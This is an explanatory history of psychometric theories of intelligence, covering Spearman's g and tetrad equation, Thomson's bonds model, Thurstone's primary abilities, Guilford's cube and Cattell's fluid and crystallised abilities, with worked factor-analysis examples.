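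The tetrad difference is a weak test in small samples, however. Suppose tests 1 and 2 in the worked example share an extra skill, which raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.80. The first product becomes 0.80 × 0.42 = 0.336, and the tetrad difference is 0.034. With 37 people the probable error is nearly twice that, so a real second factor could easily go unnoticed. The third row, with 757 children, is better evidence on whether there is a second factor, though it covers only five tests.

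The tetrad equation also does not prove the theory on its own. Spearman proved that whenever the equation holds throughout a table, every score can be split into g and s, but the same scores might also be split in other ways. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had argued that a hierarchy could arise without a general factor.

### Similar tests and group factors

Some pairs of tests broke the rule. If a person crosses out every letter *a* on a page and then every letter *e*, the two tasks share more than g. Their correlation is therefore higher than a₁a₂, and any tetrad difference that includes it is no longer zero. Spearman found the same with counting dots one at a time and three at a time.

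The clearest demonstration came from tests that Spearman set for British Civil Service candidates. Three of the tests came in two versions, one in which candidates chose from several answers and one in which they had to supply their own. Among 2,599 candidates, the two versions of a sentence-completion test correlated at 0.61 and the two versions of an analogies test at 0.48. The product of these correlations is 0.29, whereas pairing each completion test with an analogies test gives products of only 0.20 and 0.19. As Spearman had predicted, the rule failed for tetrads that involved two versions of the same test, where the median difference was 0.033 against a probable error of 0.007. It held for the remaining tetrads, where the median difference was 0.008.

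In 1904 Spearman found that some school marks had more in common than the general factor could explain. At the preparatory school, marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated at 0.66, and marks for two kinds of French work at 0.71, while the Latin marks correlated with the French ones at 0.59. His formula, which had given about 1 everywhere else, gave 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86. He reckoned that about a quarter of what the Latin marks had in common was peculiar to Latin, and later noted that some of the boys had simply been learning Latin for longer. In 1906 he and a colleague, Felix Krueger, found that memorising syllables and numbers also overlapped, and they suggested that there might be a broader ability to memorise.

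By 1927 Spearman was calling these overlaps "group factors". Whether a skill counts as a specific factor or a group factor can depend on the test battery. The skill used in crossing out letters is a specific factor if the battery has one such test, and a group factor if it has two.

To look for broader group factors, he paired tests of a suspected ability with ordinary tests of g. In a study of about 200 boys, for example, two sets of arithmetic tests correlated at 0.74, two tests of g correlated at 0.58, and arithmetic correlated with g at 0.39. The tetrad difference is 0.74 × 0.58 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.27, five times the probable error. So boys who were good at one kind of arithmetic tended to be good at another, more than g alone would predict.

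Spearman accepted four group factors as large enough to matter in practice. He called them logical, mechanical, psychological and arithmetical ability. The psychological factor came from tests in which people said how best to behave in social situations. He added the appreciation of music as a fifth factor. In one study the mechanical factor was large among boys and absent among girls, and Spearman suspected that boys acquired it by playing with mechanical things from their second year of life.

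Spearman was more struck by the factors he failed to find. He found nothing in common between arithmetic and geometry beyond g, and so no general talent for mathematics. He also found no special ability for handling words and abstract ideas, the kind of factor Louis Thurstone put at the centre of a rival theory in the 1930s. Spearman therefore kept g as the only broad influence on most tests and treated group factors as exceptions.

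Spearman's way of deciding what counted as an exception made his theory hard to refute. He originally claimed that abilities have nothing but g in common if they are sufficiently different. When asked how different they had to be, he answered that two performances count as "quite different" as long as the tetrad equation holds. If the equation fails, that shows only that the tests were too similar. Researchers can still measure how often this happens and how broad the overlaps are, but the results depend a great deal on which tests they put together.

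Spearman drew an optimistic conclusion from the s factors. There are countless tasks, each with its own s, and a person's standing on one s does not predict their standing on another. Given enough tasks, everyone will therefore be extraordinarily good at something and extraordinarily bad at something else. He thought this was true even of the unemployed men whom others dismissed as unemployable, though he admitted that nobody knew how to discover each man's talent.

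### Mental energy and its engines

In 1904 Spearman declined to say what the general factor was. He later proposed that g measures the amount of "mental energy" a person can direct to any task. Each kind of task also needs its own "engine", probably a particular group of nerve cells, and s measures that engine's efficiency. On this view, someone who is excellent at analogies and poor at drawing has the same energy available for both but a much better engine for analogies. A test has a high loading on g if the supply of energy matters more than the quality of the engine.

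Spearman's main evidence was that mental activities compete. The Danish psychologist Alfred Lehmann had measured how hard people pulled on a device while doing sums. The sums reduced the muscular work by 22% in one experiment and 20% in another, although much more work was done in the first. Lehmann found a similar regularity when two pipes drew water from one reservoir. Spearman took such results to mean that different activities draw on a common, limited supply.

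Lehmann's experiments concern one person doing two tasks at once, whereas g describes differences between people doing one task at a time. If everyone had the same limited supply of energy, tasks would compete for it in every person, but that would not explain why some people do better than others on nearly every test. To connect the two, Spearman needed a measure of this energy that did not come from the tests, and evidence that people with high g scores have more of it.

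Physiologists objected more directly that each nerve cell produces and uses up its own energy, like a train of gunpowder, so the brain has no common store to draw on. Spearman conceded that nobody had found such a shared energy. He hoped that somebody would, and suggested that sceptics could meanwhile say that the mind behaves "as if" this energy existed. He did not need to find it to calculate g, since the calculation uses only the correlations and would be the same whatever g turned out to be.

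## Thomson's objection: a hierarchy without a general factor, 1916 to 2025

Godfrey Thomson was teaching at Armstrong College in Newcastle when he wrote his first reply to Spearman in 1914. Both men then had military work, and Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* did not appear until 1916. He accepted that test scores often form a hierarchy, but he denied that a hierarchy proves that a general factor exists. He could produce a hierarchy with dice, using only specific and group factors.

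Spearman had already tried to rule this out. If a battery contains three verbal, three numerical and three spatial tests, and each trio has its own group factor, tests within a trio will correlate highly and tests from different trios hardly at all. The correlation table will contain three blocks of high numbers, and the order of the correlations will change from row to row. Thomson pointed out that this argument assumes that group factors never overlap. If one factor affects tests a, b and c, and another affects c, d and e, then test c belongs to both groups. With enough overlaps, the table can show a hierarchy instead of separate blocks.

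### Ten tests made of dice

Two dice totals correlate if some of the dice count towards both. Throw 20 dice and add them up, then leave some of them lying, throw some others, and add up the second set together with the dice that stayed. If all the dice are alike, the correlation over many such throws will be

r = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2).

The numerator is the number of shared dice because only these make the two totals vary together. The denominator adjusts for the spread of each total, which grows with the square root of the number of dice in it.

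In Thomson's experiment, each dice total represented a test score, and each complete set of throws represented one boy. Test d used 20 dice and test e used 21, and they shared five dice, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

A general factor is easy to imitate in this way. Thomson calculated the correlations for ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice and each had between 1 and 1,481 more of its own. He then designed a second set of ten tests that used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 were group factors that each counted towards two to five tests, and only three of them counted towards five.

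The table below gives the expected correlations for the first five tests in each set. The numbers above the diagonal come from the tests with a general factor, and those below it from the tests without one.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| b | 0.87 | – | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| c | 0.73 | 0.65 | – | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| d | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | 0.24 |
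| e | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.24 | – |

Over all ten tests, the two sets of correlations differ by only 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that a researcher would have to test more than a thousand people to reduce chance errors enough to tell which set the scores came from.

The tetrad equation would not have helped much to distinguish the two cases. For tests a, b, c and d, the three products are all 0.40 with a general factor and 0.43, 0.40 and 0.39 without one. The largest gap is about 0.05, which is smaller than the probable error in Spearman's study of 37 people.

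Thomson and some students also threw all 145 dice 36 times to produce marks for a class of 36 boys. Chance made the correlations less regular than those in the theoretical table. Tests a and b correlated at 0.82, but a few of the weaker correlations were slightly negative.

He then applied Spearman's criterion at the time, which compared whole columns of the correlation table. In a perfect hierarchy, test a's correlations with the other tests are a constant multiple of test b's, so the two columns correlate at 1. Spearman's formula corrected the correlation between columns for chance errors and left out columns in which the errors were too large. Four pairs of columns qualified, with corrected correlations of 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.11, and a stricter version of the criterion gave an average of 1.01, so the dice scores contained a general factor by Spearman's standard.

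Four pairs out of a possible 45 is little evidence for any conclusion, but Thomson noted that very few columns usually qualified in real data too. His class was not unusually small, since most of the studies on Spearman's list had no more than 36 subjects.

Thomson warned readers not to conclude from this that general ability is a fiction, and called its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went. Positive correlations mean that the tests have something in common, but the hierarchy does not show whether they share one factor or many overlapping ones.

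### Was the arrangement contrived?

Spearman replied in the same issue, writing that he had "little leisure, or indeed inclination, for controversy" (quoted in Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008, *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*). His main objection was that Thomson had chosen which tests each die would count toward. Spearman argued that a random arrangement of group factors might produce some hierarchical order, but not nearly as good as the order in real test scores. He thought it absurdly improbable that Thomson's special arrangement had occurred by chance in one study after another.

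Thomson answered that Spearman's criterion was supposed to detect general factors, and that it had detected one where none existed. His answer is sound however carefully he placed the dice. But it doesn't explain why real tests, which nobody designed to overlap in this way, form hierarchies so often.

In November and December 1918, Thomson used dice again, this time leaving the overlaps to chance. *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, a chapter in his 1921 textbook with William Brown, reports that random overlaps also produced hierarchical order, and that the criterion again indicated a general factor when there was none. He now called the hierarchy the natural order of correlation coefficients.

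This exasperated Spearman. His earlier opponents, led by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, had insisted that the hierarchy did not occur, and now Thomson said it was almost certain to occur and therefore meant nothing.

### The bonds model

Thomson worked on this idea for the rest of his career. The fullest account is in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, which he last revised in 1951. In this model, the mind has a very large number of small elements, which he called "bonds", following Thorndike. He used the word to mean only "some very simple aspect of the causal background", so a bond could be a connection between nerve cells, a habit or a piece of knowledge. Each test draws on some of the bonds, and the share it uses is its "richness", p.

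Suppose a simple mind has 108 bonds. Test 1 uses five-sixths of them (90) and test 2 uses four-sixths (72). If each test draws its bonds at random, about four-sixths of the bonds in test 1, or 60, will also be in test 2. By the dice formula, the correlation is 60 / √(90 × 72), or about 0.75.

For a pool of N bonds, the tests use p₁N and p₂N bonds and share p₁p₂N of them on average. The expected correlation is therefore

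r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

This is the same as Spearman's r₁₂ = a₁a₂ if each loading is the square root of the test's richness, so Thomson's correlations also satisfy the tetrad equation.

The two models explain these numbers very differently. Thomson added a test 3 that uses 54 bonds and a test 4 that uses 36. In Spearman's model, g explains a third of the variance in test 4, and the other two-thirds are specific to that test. In Thomson's model, probably only one of test 4's 36 bonds is unique to it, and about ten bonds appear in all four tests. Adding six more tests that each use half of the pool reduces the expected number of bonds common to all ten tests to about 0.16. Most likely, then, no bond is common to all ten tests, yet the expected correlations fit a single general factor perfectly.

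These are averages, and any particular set of tests will overlap a little more or less than expected. Thomson worked out every possible way for four tests to draw on a mind with only six bonds. The tetrad differences averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 0.20, which is far too much scatter for a good hierarchy. He repeated the exercise for twelve bonds, which involved 1,078,110 cases, and the variance fell by more than half. The variance is proportional to 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of bonds, so with 1,001 bonds the standard deviation would be about 0.014. If the mind has thousands of bonds or more, a good hierarchy would appear without specially arranged overlaps.

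This depends on the strong assumptions that tests can draw on any part of the pool with equal ease and that the bonds do not come in fixed clusters. Thomson thought the mind largely met these conditions. He drew the opposite conclusion from Spearman's, taking a hierarchy as a sign that the mind has hardly any fixed structure.

He used the same idea to explain why measurements of the body, such as Spearman's, fit the tetrad equation less well than mental tests do. Body measurements have to follow the body's organs, while a mental test can involve almost any combination of bonds.

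Thomson could also explain why the hierarchy sometimes failed in mental tests. Spearman objected in 1928 that high correlations would require each test to use nearly the whole mind. If two tests use the same number of bonds and correlate at 0.75, for instance, each must use three-quarters of all the bonds. Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on a "sub-pool", such as the bonds involved in language. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory as hard to refute as Spearman's, because he could attribute any failure of the tetrad equation to a sub-pool.

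### Would everyone be equal?

In 1927 Spearman raised an objection that he considered conclusive. If ability depends on a great many elements, and everyone has the same chance of having each one, then people will be nearly equal in ability. For example, if there are 10,000 elements and each person has a 50% chance of having each one, about 95% of people will have between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. Spearman thought real differences in ability were far larger than that.

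Thomson denied ever assuming equal chances. He wrote that some people are rich in bonds because of heredity, education or both, and that others are poor in them.

He conceded more with this answer than he acknowledged. Suppose the chance of having any given bond still averages 50%, but varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two tests of 100 bonds each would then correlate at about 0.81 even if they shared no bonds, because people with more bonds would tend to do better on both. Whatever gives some people more bonds of every kind is a general factor in the sense Spearman intended. The bonds model can do without such a factor only if a person's bonds are independent of one another, and then it has trouble explaining why people differ so much.

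### The revival and its critics

The model attracted little support for decades, but it worried some of Spearman's followers. His student Raymond Cattell later recalled "something near panic" on learning that random factors could reproduce Spearman's results.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the model in a modern form in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, arguing that it could compete with g on equal terms, both statistically and biologically. They were responding partly to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, in which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues had criticised both older theories and proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. In a sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) showed how to fit the bonds model to test scores and estimate each person's ability from it. They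 called the bonds and g models statistically indistinguishable, but "radically different" as accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that the difference is an illusion, because two tests correlate only if they share a bond that improves performance on both. A bond that could improve performance on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had assumed the general ability he claimed to do without and merely divided it into pieces. Spearman made a similar point in 1927, writing that each of Thomson's elements had brought in a little bit of g and a little bit of s.

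The algebra partly supports this, because Thomson's model does contain a general quantity, the total number of bonds a person has. A test's correlation with this total is pN / √(pN × N), or √p, which is exactly the test's loading on g. Thomson was willing to describe g as an index of "the span of the whole mind".

But a total need not be a cause. If g is a single cause, anything that raises it should improve performance on every test in proportion to that test's loading on g, whereas if g is only a count of bonds, a person who gains a few new ones will improve only on the tests that use them. Correlations between people's scores on one occasion can't distinguish these two claims about what happens inside a person. Tredoux concludes that the bonds model merely restates Spearman's ideas, which is right about the correlations but goes too far about the causes.

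Tredoux also objects to Thomson's claim that "the laws of probability alone" produce the hierarchy. He argues that the expected correlations depend only on the richness of each test, and that richness is the same quantity as the squared g loading. This argument overlooks the role of randomness. Tests that use 90 and 72 of 108 bonds could share anywhere from 54 to 72 of them. The expected overlap of 60, and with it the product rule, comes from the assumption that each test draws its bonds independently of the other.

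He is more convincing when he asks how a mind would use its bonds. Something has to divide a problem into parts, assign them and combine the results, and many problems have steps that must come in a certain order. Thomson offered no mechanism for this and expressly declined to say what a bond was. Bartholomew and his colleagues can fairly claim that test scores do not rule the model out, but they have not shown that brains work this way.

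### Looking for evidence beyond the correlations

The same table of correlations can arise from one general cause, from many overlapping ones, or from something that has little to do with how the mind works. Thomson mentions Bronson Price's 1936 suggestion that if people tend to marry partners of similar overall quality, abilities with quite separate causes will become correlated in their children. Correlated scores among AI models leave the same uncertainty about causes.

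Eysenck (1987) looked for evidence in experiments on reaction times and on evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to stimuli. According to Tredoux, he concluded that the bonds theory was unlikely. Pressing a button when a light comes on seems to need very few bonds, so scores on this task should correlate only weakly with those on a complex test. But Thomson could estimate a test's richness only from its correlations, so a defender can always say the simple task was richer than it looked. Until someone finds an independent way to count bonds, this kind of evidence can't settle much. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, judged in 1998 that the theory was too vague to falsify directly.

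Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggest a geometric test, in which each person's scores on four tests are a point in four dimensions. If a single factor alone produced the scores, then without noise the points would fall on a straight line, whereas many bonds could put them anywhere. But Spearman's specific factors would also push people off the line, however often a researcher repeated the tests to average out errors.

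Thomson tested children despite his doubts about g. By 1938 he or his staff helped examine about 160,000 of the 500,000 English children who sat the selection examination for secondary school each year. In 1939, at a symposium on the analysis of ability, he said he leaned more towards Spearman's g and group factors than towards the separate abilities Louis Thurstone had proposed. He added that surely "the real defence of g is simply that it has proved useful".

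## Thurstone, Guilford and the case for separate abilities, 1935 to 1973

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had a more practical complaint about Spearman's method than Thomson did. The tetrad equation can show whether a single common factor can account for a table of correlations. Usually one factor isn't enough, and then the equation doesn't help determine how many factors there are or which tests depend on each.

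In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone argued that when the equation failed, it only meant that some tests had more than one thing in common, and general intelligence might still be one of those things. He thought supporters of g were wrong to blame the tests, and opponents were wrong to decide that g did not exist. The successes didn't impress him either, because researchers had got them by choosing tests with only one thing in common or by throwing out the tests that broke the rule.

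One of Thurstone's examples was a set of twenty tests that William Brown, Thomson's former co-author, had used to support Spearman. A colleague had computed some 15,000 tetrad differences for them. Thurstone found that the correlations needed two factors, and that the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster to be g and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it was just as logical to call the verbal cluster g and treat perception as the special ability.

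### Extracting several factors

Thurstone's procedure, the centroid method, removes one factor at a time until only chance errors are left. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are verbal, tests 3 and 4 are spatial, and the correlations are 0.65 within each pair and 0.33 between the pairs:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Test 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
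| Test 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Test 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The diagonal contains each test's communality instead of the usual 1s. Communality is Thurstone's term for the share of a test's variance that comes from factors it has in common with other tests. With real data, researchers have to estimate the communalities, but in this example they are all 0.65.

A test's loading on the first factor is the sum of its column divided by the square root of the sum of the whole table. For every test, this is 1.96 / √7.84 = 1.96 / 2.8 = 0.7. The factor therefore accounts for a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between any two tests. Subtracting 0.49 from every cell leaves 0.16 within the pairs and −0.16 between them, so one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

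The remaining values add up to zero, which would make the next division impossible. Thurstone avoided this by temporarily reversing the scores on some tests. With tests 3 and 4 reversed, every cell becomes 0.16, each column adds up to 0.64, and the loadings are 0.64 / √2.56 = 0.4. Undoing the reversal changes the loadings of tests 3 and 4 to −0.4. Subtracting this second factor leaves only zeros.

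The first factor looks like a general ability, and the second like a contrast between skill with words and skill with shapes. Among people at the same overall level, those who score high on the second factor are relatively better with words.

### Turning the axes

The two loadings of each test can serve as its coordinates on a graph. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their first loadings together, do the same with their second loadings, and add the results. Geometrically, this sum depends only on how far the two points are from the origin and on the angle between them. Neither changes if one turns the axes and leaves the points where they are. After a turn of 45 degrees, the new loadings are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

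| | General | Contrast | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Test 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Test 3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Test 4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The correlation within a pair is now 0.78² + 0.21² = 0.65, and between the pairs it is 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33, the same as before. But two group factors, one mainly verbal and one mainly spatial, have replaced the general factor. Every other angle would fit equally well, so the correlations cannot show which description is right.

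Thurstone compared this to a problem in physics. A physicist can describe a particle's acceleration as the effect of one force or of three forces along the x, y and z axes, and it makes no sense to ask how many forces there really are. He still hoped to find the position of the factor axes that corresponded to independent genetic elements.

### Simple structure

Thurstone chose among rotations by looking for "simple structure", a rule he set out in a 1935 book also called *The Vectors of Mind*. In a simple structure, each test depends on only some of the factors and each factor affects only some of the tests, so many loadings are close to zero. More exactly, each test should have at least one zero loading, and each factor should have zero loadings on at least as many tests as there are factors.

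The idea is that a given task probably doesn't use every ability. An arithmetic word problem may require reading and arithmetic but no memory for faces. Rotation also removes negative loadings, which Thurstone found hard to interpret because they imply that having more of an ability makes a person worse at a task.

In the four-test example, the verbal and spatial factors come closer to simple structure than the general factor and the contrast do, but each test still has a loading of 0.21 on the other factor. Axes at right angles can't do better, because the two clusters of tests are only about 59 degrees apart. Thurstone therefore let the axes lean towards each other. With one axis through the centre of each cluster, every test has a loading of 0.81 on its own factor and zero on the other. The two factors then correlate at 0.33 / 0.65, or 0.51.

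Simple structure rules out any factor that affects every test, so failing to find g after such a rotation is not evidence that g does not exist. In this example, whatever the verbal and spatial tests have in common now appears as the correlation between the two factors.

Thurstone's better argument for his rule was that the factors should not change whenever a researcher changes the battery of tests. An axis through the middle of all the tests moves towards the verbal cluster if the researcher adds verbal tests, while an axis through the spatial cluster can stay where it is. He conceded that the central axis could be a rough measure of intelligence, but thought it would "probably have no fundamental psychological or genetic meaning".

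### The primary mental abilities

In 1938 Thurstone published *Primary Mental Abilities*, a study in which 240 student volunteers took 56 tests. He named seven main abilities:

| Ability | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Choosing the word that means the same as another |
| Word fluency | Writing down words that begin with a given letter |
| Number | Adding and multiplying |
| Space | Telling whether a shape is a turned copy or a mirror image |
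| Memory | Recalling which number went with which word |
| Perceptual speed | Finding identical pictures quickly |
| Induction | Working out the rule behind a series of letters |

Thurstone had also proposed a separate ability for deduction, but it did not reappear consistently in later studies. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), he and his wife, Thelma Gwinn Thurstone, said their first interpretation of it had been wrong. They did not think their list of primary abilities was complete, or that a primary ability was an indivisible element of the mind.

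The 1941 study provides some of the best evidence that such abilities can be distinct. Eighth-grade children in Chicago took sixty tests in eleven one-hour sessions. Two of the tests loaded on different factors even though both involved synonyms. In one, the children picked the right word from those printed on the page, and the test had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and 0.02 on word fluency. In the other, they supplied three synonyms for an easy word, and the loadings were −0.01 on verbal comprehension and 0.51 on word fluency.

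The battery's three dot-counting tests were unrelated to the number factor but formed a factor of their own, which the Thurstones couldn't explain. They also found a third verbal factor that they couldn't identify, and asked readers for suggestions.

They wanted schools to replace the IQ with a profile of six scores. They didn't object to averaging the scores, only to treating the average as a measure of one basic ability. Some of Thurstone's earlier results support this objection. In a set of nine tests, the Stanford-Binet clustered with the verbal tests, well away from the mazes and puzzles, so its single score seems to have favored verbal ability.

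### The general factor returns

Thurstone gave the correlations from his study of students to Harry Harman and to Karl Holzinger, who had worked with Spearman. Their *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses* (1938) used a "bi-factor" model, in which every test loads on a general factor and most tests also load on a group factor. For the four invented tests, such a model gives loadings of 0.57 (√0.33) on the general factor and 0.57 (√0.32) on a verbal or spatial factor. It again fits perfectly, but the general factor now explains 33% of the variance instead of 49%.

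Holzinger and Harman counted 57 tests in the real data. In their preliminary calculation, the general factor had loadings between 0.25 and 0.87, and the average of the squared loadings shows that it explained about 30% of the variance. The remaining errors were no larger than expected by chance. After they removed the general factor, their group factors closely resembled Thurstone's abilities. The tests in their arithmetical group matched his number factor exactly, and their space and memory groups agreed closely with his.

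They acknowledged that their analysis had a general factor because they had assumed one and because nearly all the correlations were positive. Thurstone's rule had likewise excluded such a factor by assumption. Spearman and Hans Eysenck published their own reanalyses in 1939 and also found a general factor. Thurstone's study therefore gave no evidence against g, and his students were a selected group, which made them a poor sample for settling the question.

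Thurstone himself found a general factor when he studied children. In eighth-graders, the primary abilities correlated with one another more strongly than he had found in adults. Verbal comprehension, for example, correlated at 0.42 with both word fluency and induction. One can factor-analyse these correlations in the same way as test scores, and a factor found this way is called a second-order factor.

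In the four-test example, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.51. If both depend equally on a second-order factor, each has a loading of √0.51, or 0.71, on it. Each test has a loading of 0.81 on its own factor, so its correlation with the second-order factor is about 0.57, the same as its loading on the general factor in the bi-factor model.

Thurstone and Thurstone did this with the six abilities they thought were clearest, using the 710 children who had completed every test. They then gave a shorter battery of 21 tests to 437 other children. In both groups, a single second-order factor accounted for most of the correlations. These are its loadings:

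| Primary ability | 710 children, 60 tests | 437 children, 21 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Induction | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Word fluency | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Space | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Number | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Memory | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Some of these figures differ greatly between the two groups, especially the one for memory, and the Thurstones warned that correlations between primary abilities were usually unstable. They still thought the result seemed to support Spearman's claim, though they doubted he would accept their support because he had criticized their work so heavily. They noted that his favorite tests of g looked like tests of induction, the ability with the highest loading in the second group.

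A general factor appeared in college students' scores as well as children's. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) reports one for 170 engineering freshmen, along with factors for reasoning, verbal ability and perhaps memory.

In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) explained the idea with a collection of rectangular boxes. He took many measurements of each box, such as the area of the top and the diagonal of the front, and analysed them as if they were test scores. The analysis gave three factors: length, width and height. These correlated because large boxes tend to be large in every direction, and their correlations gave a second-order factor naturally called size.

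The general factor in the children's scores could be a summary, just as a box's size summarizes its length, width and height without causing them. Thurstone added that the primary abilities might correlate only because of how a researcher had selected the subjects. If the same pattern kept appearing in groups selected in different ways, he thought, psychologists would be obliged to find the cause.

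By this point Spearman had accepted some group factors and Thurstone had accepted a general one. They still disagreed about which mattered more, but both kinds of factor could fit into one hierarchy, as in John Carroll's later three-level model.

### Guilford's cube

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford went much further than Thurstone in dividing intelligence into separate abilities. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he first applied Thurstone's method to personality. He and his wife, Ruth Guilford, wrote 35 questions about introversion and extraversion, which many psychologists then regarded as a single dimension. They found that the answers reflected several distinct traits.

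In the late 1950s he began to develop a similar view of intelligence, the structure-of-intellect model. Guilford classified every intellectual task by the operation a person performs, the content they work with and the product they come up with. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (1966) lists these categories:

| Operations | Contents | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Figural | Units |
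| Memory | Symbolic | Classes |
| Divergent production | Semantic | Relations |
| Convergent production | Behavioral | Systems |
| Evaluation | | Transformations |
| | | Implications |

Convergent production means finding the one right answer, and divergent production means thinking of many possible answers. Symbolic content includes letters and digits, semantic content is meanings, and behavioral content is other people's actions and feelings. A vocabulary test measures the cognition of semantic units. Naming as many white, edible things as possible is an example of the divergent production of semantic units.

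Guilford pictured the model as a cube made of smaller blocks, each a separate ability. Multiplying the categories together gave 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 abilities. This was a prediction about what researchers would find, and by 1971 Guilford reported finding nearly a hundred of them. He later divided some of the categories further, which raised the total to 150 and then to 180. He placed the factors at right angles, so they were uncorrelated by design and there could be no g at a second level. Unlike Howard Gardner's later theory of multiple intelligences, the model rested on a long series of factor analyses, so other researchers could check it using the same method.

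### A method that could confirm anything

In most of his studies, Guilford wrote down in advance which tests should load highly on which factors, then rotated the axes to match this target as closely as possible, rather than looking for simple structure. Psychologists call this a Procrustes rotation, after the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit the bed.

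All rotations fit the correlations equally well, so an analyst can reasonably use theory to choose one. But an analyst with many factors can find an axis to suit almost any prediction. Suppose three tests don't correlate with one another at all, and each has a communality of 0.60. Their points are √0.60, or 0.77, from the origin, in three directions at right angles. An axis midway between the three directions gives each test a loading of 0.77 / √3, or 0.45. Researchers commonly treated a loading of 0.30 as large enough to interpret, so these three unrelated tests would seem to share an ability.

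This would not have worked in the example with two verbal and two spatial tests. Tests 1 and 2 have the same loadings on both factors, so no rotation could separate them and group test 1 with test 3. The freedom to regroup tests comes from having many factors and only a few tests for each, and Guilford's model called for a great many factors.

In 1973 the psychologists John Horn and J. R. Knapp showed that Guilford's data had this problem. They made up theories by assigning his tests to factors at random, then rotated the axes to match them, as he had done with his own theory. The random theories got about as much support as Guilford's had.

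If a method confirms random theories about as often as the theory under test, its confirmations provide very little evidence, however many there are. Guilford's abilities may still exist, but to support his model he needed analyses that could have contradicted it.

*Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) compared Guilford's model with one rival on seven of his own data sets. No version with uncorrelated factors fitted the data. Among the versions with correlated factors, Guilford's fitted better than the rival, so his way of classifying tasks may have some value. But the results contradicted his claim that the abilities are independent, and in the same year Guilford himself published a search for higher-order factors among them.

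## Fluid and crystallised ability and the three-level model, 1941 to the present

In the early 1940s Raymond Cattell, a former student of Spearman's and no relation of James McKeen Cattell, proposed that adults have two general abilities instead of one. Fluid ability (Gf) is the ability to see relations in new material, such as the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallised ability (Gc) is the knowledge and habits that people needed fluid ability to acquire but can now use without it. For example, people rely on Gf when they first learn long division and on Gc once they have practised it for years.

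Part of the idea came from research on brain injuries. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield in Montreal, and *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes several cases. One man, whose right temporal lobe Penfield had removed, scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. Another man's Stanford-Binet IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgery on both frontal lobes. Hebb concluded that people may need intellectual power to learn something but not to retain it. He called the power "intelligence A" and the skill that comes from experience "intelligence B".

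Hebb and Cattell spoke within an hour of each other at a psychologists' meeting in September 1941. The published summary of Cattell's talk does not mention fluid or crystallised ability, and the terms first appeared in print in his 1943 paper. There he acknowledged that Hebb had "independently stated very clearly what constitutes two thirds" of the theory. Brown concludes from their letters that Cattell had adopted Hebb's two kinds of intelligence and renamed them.

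### Ageing and investment

Cattell thought that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines, so that adults do best at what they have already learned. Later studies broadly support this. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) write in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* that both abilities grow during childhood, but that from young adulthood fluid scores fall while crystallised scores stay level or rise.

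Factor analysis could not have shown this, because it works from the correlations between tests. If everyone lost ten points on a reasoning test between the ages of 20 and 70 and none on a vocabulary test, the correlation between the two tests would not change. Two abilities can therefore correlate highly and still change differently with age, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

The size of the decline is less certain. Most fluid tests have a time limit, and older people work more slowly. In 1936 the psychologist Irving Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults aged from 20 to over 70 and found that scores fell more steeply with age on timed tests than on untimed tests. Crystallised tests mostly cover vocabulary and school knowledge, so they miss much of what a nurse or a farmer has learned since leaving school.

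Cattell's investment theory explains why the two abilities correlate even though they change differently with age. Children "invest" fluid ability in learning, and those who have more of it learn more from the same schooling. Interest and opportunity also affect how much they learn, so the correlation is not perfect.

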